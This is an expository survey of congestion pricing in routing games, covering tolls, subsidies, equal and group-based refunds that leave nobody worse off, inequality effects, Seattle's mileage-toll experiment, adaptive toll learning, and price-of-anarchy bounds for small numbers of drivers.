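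If the planner wants to minimize travel time instead, that formula doesn't help, because a toll worth half a unit of time is a different sum of money for each user. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, prove that for one origin and one destination, suitable tolls exist that charge every user of a road the same amount. They construct a rule that adjusts any set of tolls towards a better one, prove that it must leave some set unchanged, and show that those tolls make the optimum an equilibrium. The result requires every agent to care about money at least a little. If 60 percent of the agents on Pigou's roads ignored money, no toll could reduce the narrow road's share of traffic to half. Fleischer and colleagues and *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* extend the result to many origins and destinations.

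### When an equal refund is enough

Cole and colleagues do not consider refunds, partly because refunds that cancelled the burden of the tolls would have to differ from user to user. Leaving nobody worse off is a weaker requirement, and giving everyone the same refund can meet it even if the planner doesn't know how any user values time.

Suppose all agents make the same trip and the routes differ only in travel time and toll. An agent who values time at v picks their cheapest route, so their cost is at most the average over all routes, weighted by how many people use each. That average is v · t̄ plus the average toll, where t̄ is the average travel time. An equal refund gives back the average toll, so nobody's cost after the refund exceeds v · t̄. Without tolls, every route in use takes the same time T, and the agent's cost is v · T. If tolls lower the average travel time, everyone gains,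 whatever their v. Liu, Guo and Yang (2009), in *Pareto-improving and revenue-neutral congestion pricing schemes in two-mode traffic networks*, credit this result to the transport economist Jonas Eliasson.

If the routes also differ in price before any toll, or if people make different trips, a balanced budget no longer ensures that nobody loses.

### Cars and transit

Liu and colleagues study a congested highway beside a transit line that is slower but cheaper and never crowded. In their numerical example, 100 people travel. Transit takes 80 minutes, and the highway takes 26 + f²/50 minutes when f people drive. The example doesn't specify a currency, but if its money units are cents, driving costs $1 more than transit and people's values of time are spread evenly from 0 to 50 cents a minute.

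Without tolls, the 50 people with the highest values of time drive, and each takes 76 minutes. Total travel time is lowest with 30 drivers, who take 44 minutes each. A highway toll of $11.60 reduces the number of drivers to 30. A toll of $8.12 with a transit subsidy of $3.48 has the same effect, because the price difference between the two modes is the same, and under this second scheme the toll revenue equals the subsidies paid.

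| Value of time (cents per minute) | Choice before and after | Gain with the toll alone | Gain with toll and subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Transit, transit | $0 | $3.48 |
| 30 | Car, transit | −$0.20 | $3.28 |
| 35 | Car, indifferent | −$0.40 | $3.08 |
| 40 | Car, car | $1.20 | $4.68 |
| 50 | Car, car | $4.40 | $7.88 |

With the toll alone, the 22.5 percent of travelers whose value of time is between 25 and about 36 cents lose. The traveler who ends up indifferent between the modes always does worst. Among people who give up driving, the loss grows as the value of time rises toward the indifferent traveler's, and among those who keep driving, the gain shrinks as the value of time falls toward it.

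To find out whether a balanced scheme helps everyone, it is therefore enough to check this one person. Let v be their value of time, F the extra money cost of driving and s the share of people on transit at the target. Since both modes now cost this traveler the same, their cost equals the average over the two, in which the toll and subsidy cancel. That is v times the new average travel time, plus (1 − s)F. Before the toll they drove, at a cost of v times the old driving time, plus F. They gain, and so does everyone else, exactly when

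new average travel time < old driving time + s · F/v.

In the example, the left side is 69.2 minutes and the right side is 78.

Liu and colleagues prove that if values of time are spread evenly over some range, any balanced scheme that lowers total travel time makes everyone better off. A wider gap between rich and poor can help the person who does worst. If everyone in the example valued time at 25 cents a minute, that person would gain $2.40. The gain is $2.67 with values spread from 15 to 35 cents, and $3.08 with the full range. It rises because the remaining drivers value speed more and pay a higher toll, which funds a larger subsidy. The effect reverses if the new average travel time is longer than the old driving time.

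These results assume a fixed number of travelers. Liu and colleagues point out that if the number could change, a transit subsidy could attract trips that are not worth making, much like the refund paid only to travelers on Pigou's roads.

### Why the spread of values matters

Nie and Liu (2010), in *Existence of self-financing and Pareto-improving congestion pricing*, study the same choice between highway and transit with other distributions of the value of time. They line people up from the highest value of time to the lowest and plot the values as a curve. If the curve is concave, so that it falls slowly at first and faster later, then under mild assumptions some toll scheme pays for itself, reduces travel time and leaves nobody worse off. Evenly spread values give a straight line, which still counts as concave. The curve is not concave if a few people value time far more than the rest.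 For distributions in general, they find no guarantee that such a scheme exists.

This example shows how a balanced scheme can fail. Suppose a highway trip takes one minute for each driver on the road, transit takes 70 minutes, and driving costs $5 more than transit. Of 100 people, 40 value a minute at 60 cents, 10 at 50 cents and 50 at 20 cents. Without tolls, the first two groups drive, and each trip takes 50 minutes. The planner wants the 50-cent group to take transit, which would cut the highway trip to 40 minutes.

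The 40 remaining drivers each save 10 minutes, which they value at $6, so a toll above $6 leaves them worse off. Each person in the middle group saves $5 in driving costs but travels 20 minutes longer, which they value at $10, so they need a subsidy of at least $5. Paying all 60 transit riders $5 each costs $300, but a $6 toll on 40 drivers raises only $240. No balanced toll and subsidy can therefore keep both groups from being worse off, although the plan lowers total travel time by 200 minutes and total cost by $190.

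Most of the subsidy goes to the 50 people who were already on transit and lost nothing. Nie and Liu conclude that a planner may need outside money to protect everyone, even after returning all the toll revenue. The alternative is to vary the refund from person to person.

### Refunds that differ by group

Guo and Yang (2010), in *Pareto-improving congestion pricing and revenue refunding with multiple user classes*, group travelers who make the same trip and value time equally. They prove that refunds by group can make everyone better off than without tolls if and only if the tolls lower total travel time, converted into money at each person's own rate.

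To prove that a lower total cost is enough, let C₀ be the total cost without tolls, C the total cost with tolls, excluding the toll payments, and R the toll revenue.

1. Everyone in a group bears the same cost at equilibrium, since they make the same trip and compare routes in the same way. Write aₘ for the cost per person in group m without tolls, and bₘ for the cost with tolls but before any refund.
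2. Give each person in group m a refund of bₘ − aₘ. This returns everyone to their old cost exactly. As with an equal refund, traffic stays the same.
3. Added up over all travelers, the bₘ come to C + R and the aₘ come to C₀. These refunds therefore use up C + R − C₀ of the revenue.
4. The planner has C₀ − C left. If this is positive, the planner can give everyone a share of it, and everyone is better off than before the toll.

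The converse also holds. When the planner returns all the revenue, people's costs after refunds add up to C, so they cannot all have fallen unless C is lower than C₀.

Some of these refunds can be negative, so a group that saves a lot of time pays an extra fee. Liu and Nie (2017) find that the same condition is necessary and sufficient in larger networks with both cars and transit, if the planner can treat people differently.

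In the last example, a highway toll of $11 with no transit subsidy raises $440. Each remaining driver pays $11 to save $6 worth of time, and each person in the middle group loses $5 by switching, so everyone in these two groups needs $5 to break even. The other 50 people need nothing. These payments use $250 and leave $190, which equals the fall in total cost. If the $190 is split equally among all 100 people, the refund is $6.90 for everyone who used to drive and $1.90 for everyone else. The planner here doesn't need to know anyone's value of time, only who drove before the toll.

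Usually the planner would need to know more, and Guo and Yang concede that individual values of time are hard to identify. They therefore also study refunds that depend on the trip but not on the value of time, and give a sufficient condition for such refunds to leave everyone better off. Checking it requires only the average toll and average travel time for each trip. The averaging argument for equal refunds may explain why these averages can be enough. If the planner returns each trip's average toll to the people who make that trip, nobody loses as long as no trip's average travel time rises. This condition fails for the smaller group in Milchtaich's example of two bridges.

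Guo and Yang's theorem assumes a fixed number of trips. They drop this assumption in Guo and Yang (2014), *Pareto-Improving Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding with Elastic Demand*.

### Wealth inequality

Tolls can leave everyone better off and still widen the gap between rich and poor. Jalota and colleagues start from a 2019 result known as the "Inequity Theorem", which shows that any tolls without refunds increase inequality among people who make the same trip and whose value of time is proportional to income. Without tolls, everyone spends the same time travelling and so loses the same fraction of their income. On a tolled route, people with lower incomes lose a larger fraction because everyone pays the same toll.

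Jalota and colleagues prove that refunds can reverse this. They assume that the planner knows each group's income, value of time and trip, that the number of trips is fixed, and that travel costs reduce income. Their result holds for any measure of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, that stays the same when all incomes grow by the same percentage, rises when the rich gain a larger percentage than the poor, and falls when the poor gain a larger percentage.

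Their scheme is Guo and Yang's, with the surplus C₀ − C divided equally. Everyone ends up with the income they would have had after an untolled trip, plus the same sum of money. This sum is a larger percentage of a smaller income, so inequality cannot be higher than it was without tolls. If everyone makes the same trip and values time in proportion to income, inequality is also no higher than before anyone travelled.

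That stronger result can fail when trips differ. In Jalota and colleagues' counterexample, a rich group has its own road with a travel time of 1/2, and a poor group of the same size uses Pigou's two roads. Tolls with refunds could reduce the poor group's average travel time from 1 to 3/4, so the published proof is wrong that no scheme acceptable to both groups can change anyone's cost. Its conclusion still holds, because even at 3/4 the poor group has a longer travel time than the rich group and loses a larger share of its income.

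Jalota and colleagues also show that efficiency and equality do not conflict among schemes that leave nobody worse off. A lower total cost leaves more surplus to share, so the planner should first minimize total cost and then decide who gets the surplus. To reduce the Gini coefficient as much as possible, the planner gives the surplus to the poorest group until that group's income reaches the next poorest group's, then to both groups, and so on. If the 50 transit riders in the earlier example are by far the poorest, they get the whole $190, or $3.80 each, while everyone else receives $5 and breaks even.

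Even in theory, the poor can gain no more than the fall in total cost unless somebody else loses. Jalota and colleagues warn that if a government introduces the tolls but doesn't pay the refunds, people on low incomes will be worse off than before.

### Evidence from Seattle

A toll experiment in the Seattle area shows how hard it would be to find the right refunds. In 2005 the regional planning council fitted GPS meters to the cars of 255 volunteer households. After recording their driving for several months, it charged them by the mile from July 2005 to April 2006. Rates ranged from nothing late at night to 50 cents a mile on freeways between 4 and 7 p.m., and other tolled roads cost half as much. The council gave each household an account to cover the tolls and let it keep whatever was left, so drivers had a reason to save but never paid out of pocket.

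Sallee and Tarduno (2022), in *Can Rebates Foster Equity in Congestion Pricing Programs?*, use these records to estimate what real tolls would cost drivers. The lowest-income drivers would pay an average of 6.7 percent of their weekly income, and the highest-income drivers 0.8 percent. The rich would still pay more in dollars. The median toll bill would be about $27 a week for households with incomes under $20,000 and $48 for those above $200,000.

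Refunding all the revenue in equal shares would more than reverse this on average. Low-income households would gain 3.8 percent of their weekly income, and high-income households would lose 0.5 percent. Sallee and Tarduno calculate that refunding 52 percent of the revenue in equal shares would be enough to keep the Gini coefficient at its original level.

Bills varied widely around the averages, even among households with similar incomes. The median bill was $28.50 a week with a standard deviation of $21.80, and income explained only 8 percent of the variation. Adding factors such as the number of children, cars and weekly commutes raised this to 24 percent. A poor household that has to drive a long way at rush hour would therefore lose under equal refunds, and a planner could not easily identify it.

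Mileage before the experiment was a better predictor, explaining 40 percent. But richer households drive more, so refunds based on past mileage would give them more money and reduce the average gain for low-income households from 3.8 to 0.7 percent of income. Such refunds also work only if people do not expect them, because drivers who know that this year's mileage will determine next year's refund have a reason to drive more.

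Sallee and Tarduno apply a test that Sallee derived in 2019. If a planner's predictions of people's toll bills are wrong on average by more than twice the average benefit of reduced traffic, some people must lose, however the planner sets the refunds. Using traffic estimates from other research, Sallee and Tarduno put the benefit at $1.86 per vehicle, so some people must lose if the average error is above $3.72. Predictions from past mileage were wrong by an average of $10.47 a week, and using all the available data reduced the error only to $6.96.

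The experiment was too small to reduce traffic, so the burdens do not include any time drivers would save if traffic fell. It also included only households with a regular commuter on the tolled roads and excluded people without cars, which probably makes the tolls look more regressive than they would be across the whole population.

### Leaving some lanes free

Hall (2021), in *Can Tolling Help Everyone?*, instead asks whether tolls could leave nobody worse off even before any refunds. If so, nobody would need to work out who should get which refund.

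Queues reduce the number of cars a road can carry. Hall (2020) reports in *HOT Lanes* that traffic flow on one San Diego freeway regularly falls by 12 percent once a queue forms. A toll on some lanes that rises towards the height of rush hour spreads out departures and prevents the queue, so those lanes carry more cars than they did when they were free. This leaves fewer drivers in the other lanes, and travel times fall there too.

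Hall uses survey and travel-time data from California's State Route 91 to estimate how drivers differ in their value of time, their preferred arrival time and their willingness to arrive early or late. A model of rush-hour traffic then predicts the effect of tolls:

| Dollars per driver per year | All lanes tolled | Half the lanes tolled |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain, society as a whole | 2,400 | 1,740 |
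| Average gain, drivers only | 1,080 | 760 |
| Largest loss for any type of driver | 2,390 | 0 |

Poor drivers with fixed schedules lose the most when all lanes have tolls, because they must now pay money for a rush-hour trip instead of waiting in the queue. If the gap between the first two rows is toll revenue, an equal refund would return $1,320 a year to each driver, and the worst-hit would still lose more than $1,000. Tolling half the lanes keeps almost three quarters of the total gain and harms nobody in the model. The planner could then refund the revenue in any proportions without making anyone worse off than before the tolls.

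These predictions are based on data from one road. The Cato Institute's summary of the research extends them to all urban highways in the United States and estimates a gain of over $30 billion a year, assuming that drivers everywhere have the same preferences as those on State Route 91. Hall's review of 11 existing toll-lane projects suggests that people with low incomes also use such lanes. They made up about 24 percent of users on average, although the share ranged from 4 to 61 percent and definitions of low income varied.

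## Reaching the target when agents adapt and the planner sees only part

Most of the schemes so far start from a target the planner has already computed. To compute it, the planner must know how many people want to travel, what their trips are worth to them and sometimes how they trade time for money. A planner who can only count cars doesn't know most of this, and drivers who have just encountered a new toll are not yet at equilibrium. Tolls that adjust to traffic can still lead to the optimum, but the conditions for this are stricter when drivers differ in how they value time or respond to money.

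### Pricing current congestion

In the 2002 paper that introduced the weighted tolls described earlier, Sandholm considers a planner who knows each road's delay curve and current traffic but cannot tell drivers apart. The planner could ask drivers what their trips are worth and assign routes, but drivers could ignore the assignments. A toll that made one route the best choice whatever others do would not work either, because identical drivers would all take that route. Sandholm therefore looks for tolls under which drivers learn to use the network efficiently.

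Marginal-cost tolls based on current traffic make total travel time the potential function, as before. Sandholm proves that traffic then reaches the optimum from any starting point if the total delay on each road, x · c(x), is strictly convex. Total welfare (the negative of total delay) is then concave and has a single peak. The convexity condition rules out delay curves that flatten too sharply as traffic grows.

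The theorem covers any smooth process in which drivers, on the whole, move towards cheaper routes and keep moving until nobody can gain by switching. Pure imitation does not qualify, because nobody can copy a driver on an empty route, but it still leads to the optimum if every route has some users at the start.

The planner does not need to know the number of drivers or the optimum. Once traffic settles, the planner can observe the optimum on the roads and fix the tolls at their current values. These fixed tolls return traffic to the optimum after a disturbance, as long as delays strictly increase with traffic.

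If people can stay at home, the planner still does not need to know what their trips are worth, but the choice of toll matters more. Sandholm's weighted tolls make each driver bear a fraction w of the trip's full marginal cost. With a fixed number of drivers, any w leads to the optimum. But when people can stay at home, the budget-balancing weight of 3/4 from Pigou's roads leads to too many trips, because people will make any trip worth at least three quarters of its full marginal cost. Full marginal-cost tolls with an equal refund to the whole population avoid this problem.

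Departure times add another difficulty. Early drivers can delay late ones but not the reverse, so the game has no potential function before tolls. In a sequel, Sandholm proves that pricing current delays creates a potential function, and that traffic again reaches the optimum if welfare is concave.

Suppose a road's delay equals its traffic, and half of the early traffic still slows down late drivers. If 60 percent of drivers leave early and 40 percent late, one more early driver adds 0.6 to other early drivers' total delay and 0.2 to late drivers'. A toll equal to the delay a driver adds for others is therefore 0.8 for early drivers and 0.4 for late drivers.

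### What random mistakes add

Concavity fails when people benefit from making the same choice. Suppose a bus trip costs 1.25 − x/2 when a share x of people ride, while driving always costs 1. Everyone riding is best, at a cost of 0.75 each. The marginal-cost rule pays each rider x/2, which lowers their cost to 1.25 − x. But if nobody rides, the subsidy is zero and driving is cheaper. People switch to the bus only if more than a quarter already ride, so they can get stuck with everyone driving.

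Sandholm (2005), in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, shows that occasional mistakes can free them. The model has finitely many agents, who revise their choices one at a time. Each picks an option with probability proportional to e^(payoff/ε), so worse options are less likely, and a smaller ε means fewer mistakes. The price of each option is its current effect on everyone else, which makes total payoff W the potential function. By a theorem of Lawrence Blume, the share of time that the group spends in any state is then, in the long run, proportional to

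e^(W/ε).

If W is higher by 1 in one state than in another and ε is 0.1, the group spends about 22,000 times as long in the better state. As ε approaches zero, the group spends nearly all its time at the optimum, even if welfare is not concave.

Reaching this long-run outcome may take a very long time, though. With 100 people, about 25 would have to ride by mistake at roughly the same time before others had a reason to join them. With a million people, about 250,000 would have to. Sandholm acknowledges that the expected wait can grow exponentially with the population. The wait is much shorter in some models where people respond mainly to their neighbors, but Sandholm leaves applying these prices in such models to future work.

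### What drivers can see

Drivers may also have limited information. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) studies travelers who observe only the delay on the route they chose. With fixed marginal-cost tolls set at their optimal values, total expected travel time approaches the optimum as travelers become more patient. If the planner sets the wrong fixed tolls, the added loss is at most twice the largest error in any route's toll. This bound is loose. In the paper's two-route example, the right toll reduces total time from 1/2 to 7/16, so the bound allows an error of just over 0.03 to eliminate the whole gain.

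In Stewart and Maher's model, drivers choose a whole route at once, and their errors in judging travel times caused problems for tolls on road segments. *Approximately Optimal Toll Design for Efficiency and Equity in Arc-Based Traffic Assignment* (Chiu, 2025) instead has drivers choose the next road at each junction, also with random errors. The planner's objective includes a term for these errors, and suitable segment tolls always achieve the optimum. Adding the same amount to the toll on every road out of the origin leaves traffic unchanged. Chiu allows only nonnegative tolls and seeks those that raise the least revenue, but the argument also works for subsidies. A planner could therefore balance the budget by lowering the tolls at the origin, as in Arieli's method.

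### When drivers value time differently

When drivers value time differently, the right toll depends on who is on each road, which a traffic count does not show. Fujishima (2025), in *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, assumes that the planner knows each group's size and value of time, perhaps from wage data, but sees only total traffic.

In Fujishima's example, half the drivers are patient and value a unit of time at 1/2, and the other half are hurried and value it at 3/2. They choose between two separate roads, each with a delay equal to its share of the traffic. Without tolls, traffic splits evenly between the roads, with any mix of the two groups on each, and the average cost is 0.5. At the optimum, one road carries 5/12 of all drivers, all of them hurried. The other carries all the patient drivers and the remaining hurried ones, who make up 1/12 of the population. The average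 cost is then 0.479. Either road can be the less busy one, so there are two optima.

Halfway between the optima, each road carries half of each group, and the average cost is 0.5 again. Welfare is therefore not concave, because concavity would make the halfway point at least as good as the optima. It is not convex either, because moving everyone from the halfway point onto either road raises the cost to 1. Fujishima proves that welfare is neither concave nor convex on any network where each road's delay equals its traffic.

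This creates a problem even for a planner who can see the mix on each road and charges for current delays. At the halfway point both tolls are 1/2, so no driver gains by switching, and the planner can no longer guarantee that traffic will reach an optimum. Drivers end up at the halfway point only from certain starting mixes, and a small disturbance would let them drift towards one of the optima.

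Fujishima's alternative is to choose one of the optima and set tolls as if each road always had its optimal mix of drivers. Suppose the second road is to be the quiet one. At the optimum, drivers on the first road value time at 9/14 on average, and those on the second at 3/2. With a share x of the traffic on the first road, the tolls are

9x/14 and 3(1 − x)/2.

These tolls are usually wrong while drivers are adjusting, but they are correct at the target. Both groups prefer the first road when x is below 7/12 and the second when x is above about 0.64. Between these values, patient drivers prefer the first road and hurried drivers prefer the second, so the groups separate. The only equilibrium is the chosen optimum, x = 7/12.

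Fujishima proves that drivers reach the target from any mix in which both groups use both roads. The proof covers two groups and two separate roads, each with a delay equal to its traffic. It assumes that drivers adjust by replicator dynamics, a standard model of imitation in which a route gains users in proportion to how much better than average it performs. The tolled game has no potential function, so Fujishima constructs another function that rises as drivers approach the target. It is an open question whether the rule works with more groups, more roads or nonlinear delays.

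Fujishima does not discuss the revenue, but refunding it equally to all drivers would balance the budget in every state. At the target, drivers on the first road would receive a net 0.10 and those on the second would pay a net 0.15. The patient drivers would gain, while the cost to each hurried driver would rise from 0.75 to 0.77. The earlier guarantee for equal refunds does not apply because average travel time rises from 0.5 to 0.514. Refunds by group could leave everyone better off, but the planner would have to identify each driver's group.

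### When the response to money is unknown

A planner may also misjudge how strongly drivers respond to money. In *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games*, Ferguson, Brown and Marden (2021) compare tolls and subsidies with and without this uncertainty.

When the planner knows the response, the earlier result from *Carrots or Sticks?* holds, and subsidies do at least as well as tolls under the same limit. This is because multiplying all a driver's costs by the same positive number does not change which route is cheapest. On Pigou's roads, the marginal-cost toll makes the costs 2x and 1. Halving both gives x and 1/2, which the planner can achieve with only a subsidy of 1/2 on the wide road. The toll equals the narrow road's travel time, while the subsidy is half the wide road's.

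Suppose the limit on each payment is a fraction β of the road's travel time. For networks with straight-line costs, Ferguson and colleagues prove that the best tolls have a price of anarchy of

4/(3 + 2β − β²)

for β up to 1. The formula for subsidies has β/(1 − β) in place of β, and their price of anarchy reaches 1 at β = 1/2. Both results are for rules that set the payment on each road from its own delay curve, without using the rest of the network.

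| Limit on payments (β) | Price of anarchy with tolls | Price of anarchy with subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 0.25 | 1.164 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 1.067 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking can reverse when the planner does not know how drivers will respond. In Ferguson and colleagues' example, two equal groups of drivers share a destination. Each group chooses between its own congestible road and a slower route that always takes 1. Without payments, the price of anarchy is about 1.465. Marginal-cost tolls or equivalent subsidies reduce it to 1 if everyone responds as expected.

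If one group responds twice as strongly as expected and the other responds half as strongly, the ratio is about 1.04 with the tolls. With the subsidies, Ferguson and colleagues report 1.32, though their formula gives about 1.35. The slower route carries a subsidy of 2/3, which the more responsive group treats as worth 4/3. That is more than the trip's entire travel time, so the whole group takes the slower route and leaves its fast road empty.

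Ferguson and colleagues calculate how much the uncertainty reduces efficiency on parallel roads where travel time is a linear function of traffic and drivers use every road when there are no tolls. If the most responsive drivers react four times as strongly as the least responsive, with the planner's estimate in the middle, the price of anarchy is 1.04 for tolls and 1.07 for equivalent subsidies. If they react 16 times as strongly, it is 1.12 for tolls and 1.16 for subsidies.

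When payments are limited, subsidies still do better than tolls if drivers respond similarly. On these networks, tolls do better once the most responsive drivers react more than 1/β² times as strongly as the least responsive, or 6.25 times for a limit of β = 0.4. Without a limit, large enough tolls can bring the price of anarchy arbitrarily close to 1, but subsidies set from each road's own delay curve cannot, however large.

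### What this implies for balanced schemes

Ferguson and colleagues do not analyze schemes that combine tolls and subsidies, so what follows is an inference from their results. The table shows five such schemes on Pigou's roads. Each produces an even split, with an average travel time of 0.75, if drivers respond as expected. For each scheme, the table lists the share of drivers on the narrow road, followed by the average travel time, if all drivers respond half or twice as strongly as expected.

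| Scheme | Half the expected response | Twice the expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed toll and subsidy of 1/4 | 0.75, 0.81 | 0, 1.00 |
| Toll of x/2 and subsidy of 1/4 | 0.70, 0.79 | 0.25, 0.81 |
| Fee of 1/4 and shared pot | 0.65, 0.77 | 0.29, 0.79 |
| Marginal-cost toll with equal refund | 0.67, 0.78 | 0.33, 0.78 |
| Tolls of 19x and 9 with equal refund | 0.52, 0.75 | 0.49, 0.75 |

Arieli's fixed toll and subsidy produce the same traffic as a pure subsidy of 1/2 on the wide road, because both schemes keep the price difference between the roads at 1/2. The schemes that do better raise this difference when the narrow road fills up and lower it when it empties, which partly corrects the planner's mistake. An equal refund does not weaken this correction, so a planner can balance the budget without losing the robustness of tolls.

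The last row uses Ferguson and colleagues' method for making tolls robust. It multiplies each road's full marginal cost by ten and then subtracts the travel time drivers already bear. The tolls are so large that drivers compare roads almost entirely by price, and drivers who respond differently to money still agree on which price is lower. At the even split, the refund is 9.25, so the net payments are again a toll of 1/4 and a subsidy of 1/4. But drivers have to pay tolls many times the value of the trip and wait for the refund.

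If the planner misjudges how drivers respond, a budget that balances only at the target can also become unbalanced. If drivers respond twice as strongly as expected to Arieli's scheme, they all take the wide road and the planner loses 1/4 per driver. Under the second scheme in the table, the planner loses about 0.16. The other three schemes balance in both cases.

### Learning tolls from traffic

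A planner who can observe how drivers respond does not have to estimate it in advance. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) simulates a network like Braess's, where the toll on the shortcut builds up as drivers take that route and slowly fades. Traffic moves to the outer routes under all three learning rules tested, although the planner does not know exactly how drivers convert money into time. The planner pays no subsidies, but toll revenue becomes small as the shortcut empties, so the budget nearly balances at the target.

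*Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2024) studies a planner who does not know the delay curves either. The planner sets tolls, waits for traffic to settle, sees only the resulting equilibrium, and uses it to choose the next tolls. The number of trials needed to come within ε of the optimum grows in proportion to F²/ε, where F is the number of roads or other resources, so doubling the number of roads requires four times as many trials.

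*Learning Optimal Tax Design* aims to maximize welfare, and its abstract mentions no budget condition. But the planner could refund each trial's revenue equally among the agents and still learn the same tolls.

*Black-Box Followers, White-Box Leaders* (2026) also tunes tolls from observed traffic without a model of drivers, but does so to maximize revenue. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026), the planner adjusts payments more slowly than agents adapt. Each adjustment depends only on how the agents' current behavior affects the social objective, with no term for the budget. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) learns agents' preferences from their responses, but assumes that no agent's choice affects another's costs, which rules out congestion.

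Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, do include budget balance. Their model has a finite number of agents, such as countries that pollute the same air, whose actions change a shared state over time. If the planner knows the agents' preferences, suitable payments make the social optimum the only equilibrium and balance the budget exactly.

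If the planner does not know the agents' preferences, it estimates them over repeated seasons from noisy observations of past behavior and sets payments as if the estimates were correct. It also makes small random changes to the payments to learn more about how agents respond, and reduces these changes over time. Zhang and colleagues prove that behavior converges to the optimum and that the average budget imbalance per season approaches zero. The planner can still run a deficit in any one season, and total losses can keep growing, though more slowly than the number of seasons. The proof also assumes that agents play the exact equilibrium in every season, whereas Sandholm's drivers only have to move towards better routes.

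## A small number of agents, and payments they arrange among themselves

When only a few agents share a road or a server, an agent that switches to a different road or server can change the others' costs, tolls and refunds. The same transfers may then support several equilibria, and agents can influence their own refunds. But a small group may not need a planner, because its members can pay each other directly.

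### Four drivers on Pigou's roads

Suppose four drivers choose between a narrow road, which costs each user k/4 when k drivers take it, and a wide road, which always costs each user 1. The best allocation puts two drivers on each road, for a total cost of 3. Under the fixed toll and subsidy of 1/4 from the continuum model, this allocation is an equilibrium and the payments balance, but another allocation is also an equilibrium.

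| Drivers on the narrow road (k) | Total travel cost | Equilibrium without transfers? | Equilibrium with toll and subsidy of 1/4? | Planner's balance with transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | No | No | −1 |
| 1 | 3.25 | No | Yes | −1/2 |
| 2 | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | 3.25 | Yes | No | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | No | 1 |

With one driver on the narrow road, the other three each bear 3/4 after the subsidy. If one of them switched, the narrow road would have two users, and the switching driver would bear a cost of 1/2 plus the toll of 1/4, which is also 3/4. The driver already on the narrow road bears only 1/2 and would lose by leaving. No driver gains by switching, so the planner can end up with a deficit of 1/2.

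A slightly smaller toll and subsidy solve the problem. With a continuum of drivers, only one balanced pair of transfers supported the target. With four drivers, the target can be an equilibrium even if the costs of the two roads differ a little, because a driver who moves to the narrow road makes it slower. Any equal toll and subsidy from 1/8 to 1/4 support the even split, and strictly between those limits the even split is the only equilibrium. At 3/16, for example, drivers on the narrow road bear 11/16 and those on the wide road 13/16, but a driver who moved from the wide road to the narrow one would bear 15/16.

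Ferguson, Brown and Marden, in *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, use the same adjustment with ten drivers, where the narrow road costs k/10 when k drivers use it. They subsidize the wide road by slightly less than 1/2, which makes the even split the only equilibrium. With a subsidy of exactly 1/2, four drivers on the narrow road and six on the wide one would also be an equilibrium.

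*On the Existence of Optimal Taxes for Network Congestion Games* distinguishes taxes that make at least one equilibrium optimal from taxes that make every equilibrium optimal. If agents differ in how sensitive they are to taxes, some games with parallel roads and straight-line costs have no taxes that make every equilibrium optimal.

### Refunds that agents can influence

When k drivers use the narrow road, each driver delays each of the other k − 1 by 1/4, so the marginal-cost toll is (k − 1)/4. If the planner keeps the money, the even split of drivers is the only equilibrium.

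An equal refund to all four drivers brings back a worse equilibrium. With three drivers on the narrow road, each of them pays a toll of 1/2 and all four drivers get a refund of 3/8, so these three each bear 3/4 + 1/2 − 3/8 = 7/8. A driver who switched to the wide road would avoid the toll, but total revenue would fall and the refund would shrink to 1/8. That driver would still bear 1 − 1/8 = 7/8, and so has no reason to switch.

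The planner can avoid this by using refunds that drivers cannot change through their own choice of road. Any two drivers on the narrow road delay each other by 1/4, so each pays 1/4 for that pairing. The planner gives the resulting 1/2 to the two drivers outside the pair, 1/4 each. A driver's refund then depends only on what the other three do. The even split is again the only equilibrium, and the budget balances in every state. At the even split, the two drivers on the narrow road each pay 1/4 and the two on the wide road each receive 1/4.

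The same method works for any tolls that rise linearly with traffic, as long as there are at least three agents. Fixed tolls are even simpler, because the planner can divide each agent's toll equally among all the others.

### How much tolls can guarantee

On more complicated networks, even well-designed tolls may not reach the optimum, and marginal-cost tolls can do harm. Suppose two drivers live next to different roads, and each road costs each user 1 if one driver uses it and 2 if both do. Each driver can also use the other's road after a detour that costs 2. Total cost is lowest, at 2, when both drivers use their own road.

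Now suppose the drivers have swapped roads, so that each has a cost of 3. Without tolls, either driver would return to their own road, where the cost would be 2. A marginal-cost toll would charge that driver 1 for delaying the other, raising the cost of returning to 3. The swap is therefore an equilibrium under the toll, and its total cost of 6 is three times the optimum.

No game with straight-line costs has a worse ratio under marginal-cost tolls, according to Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*. They calculate the price of anarchy for several kinds of toll, when each road's cost is a sum of powers of its traffic with nonnegative coefficients:

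| Kind of toll | Straight-line costs | Powers up to 2 | Powers up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 2.50 | 9.58 | 41.54 |
| Marginal-cost tolls | 3.00 | 13.00 | 57.36 |
| Best fixed tolls using only each road's cost curve | 2.15 | 5.33 | 18.36 |
| Best tolls using only each road's cost curve | 2.012 | 5.101 | 15.551 |
| Tolls using information on the whole game | 2 | 5 | 15 |

Marginal-cost tolls are worse than no tolls in every column. They always make the optimum one of the equilibria, but they can also add bad equilibria, as they did for the two drivers. This is consistent with the results for a continuum. Paccagnan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of agents grows on a fixed network, but in their own worst cases the network changes with the number of agents.

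For straight-line costs, Paccagnan and colleagues report that Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos found fixed tolls that guarantee a ratio of 2. Those tolls depend on the whole game, including each driver's destination. Caragiannis and co-authors also found fixed tolls that use only each road's own cost curve and guarantee about 2.155. Paccagnan and colleagues lower this to 2.012 by letting the tolls vary with traffic, so ignoring the rest of the network makes the worst-case guarantee less than 1 percent worse than 2. The planner also does not have to recalculate these tolls when a driver changes destination.

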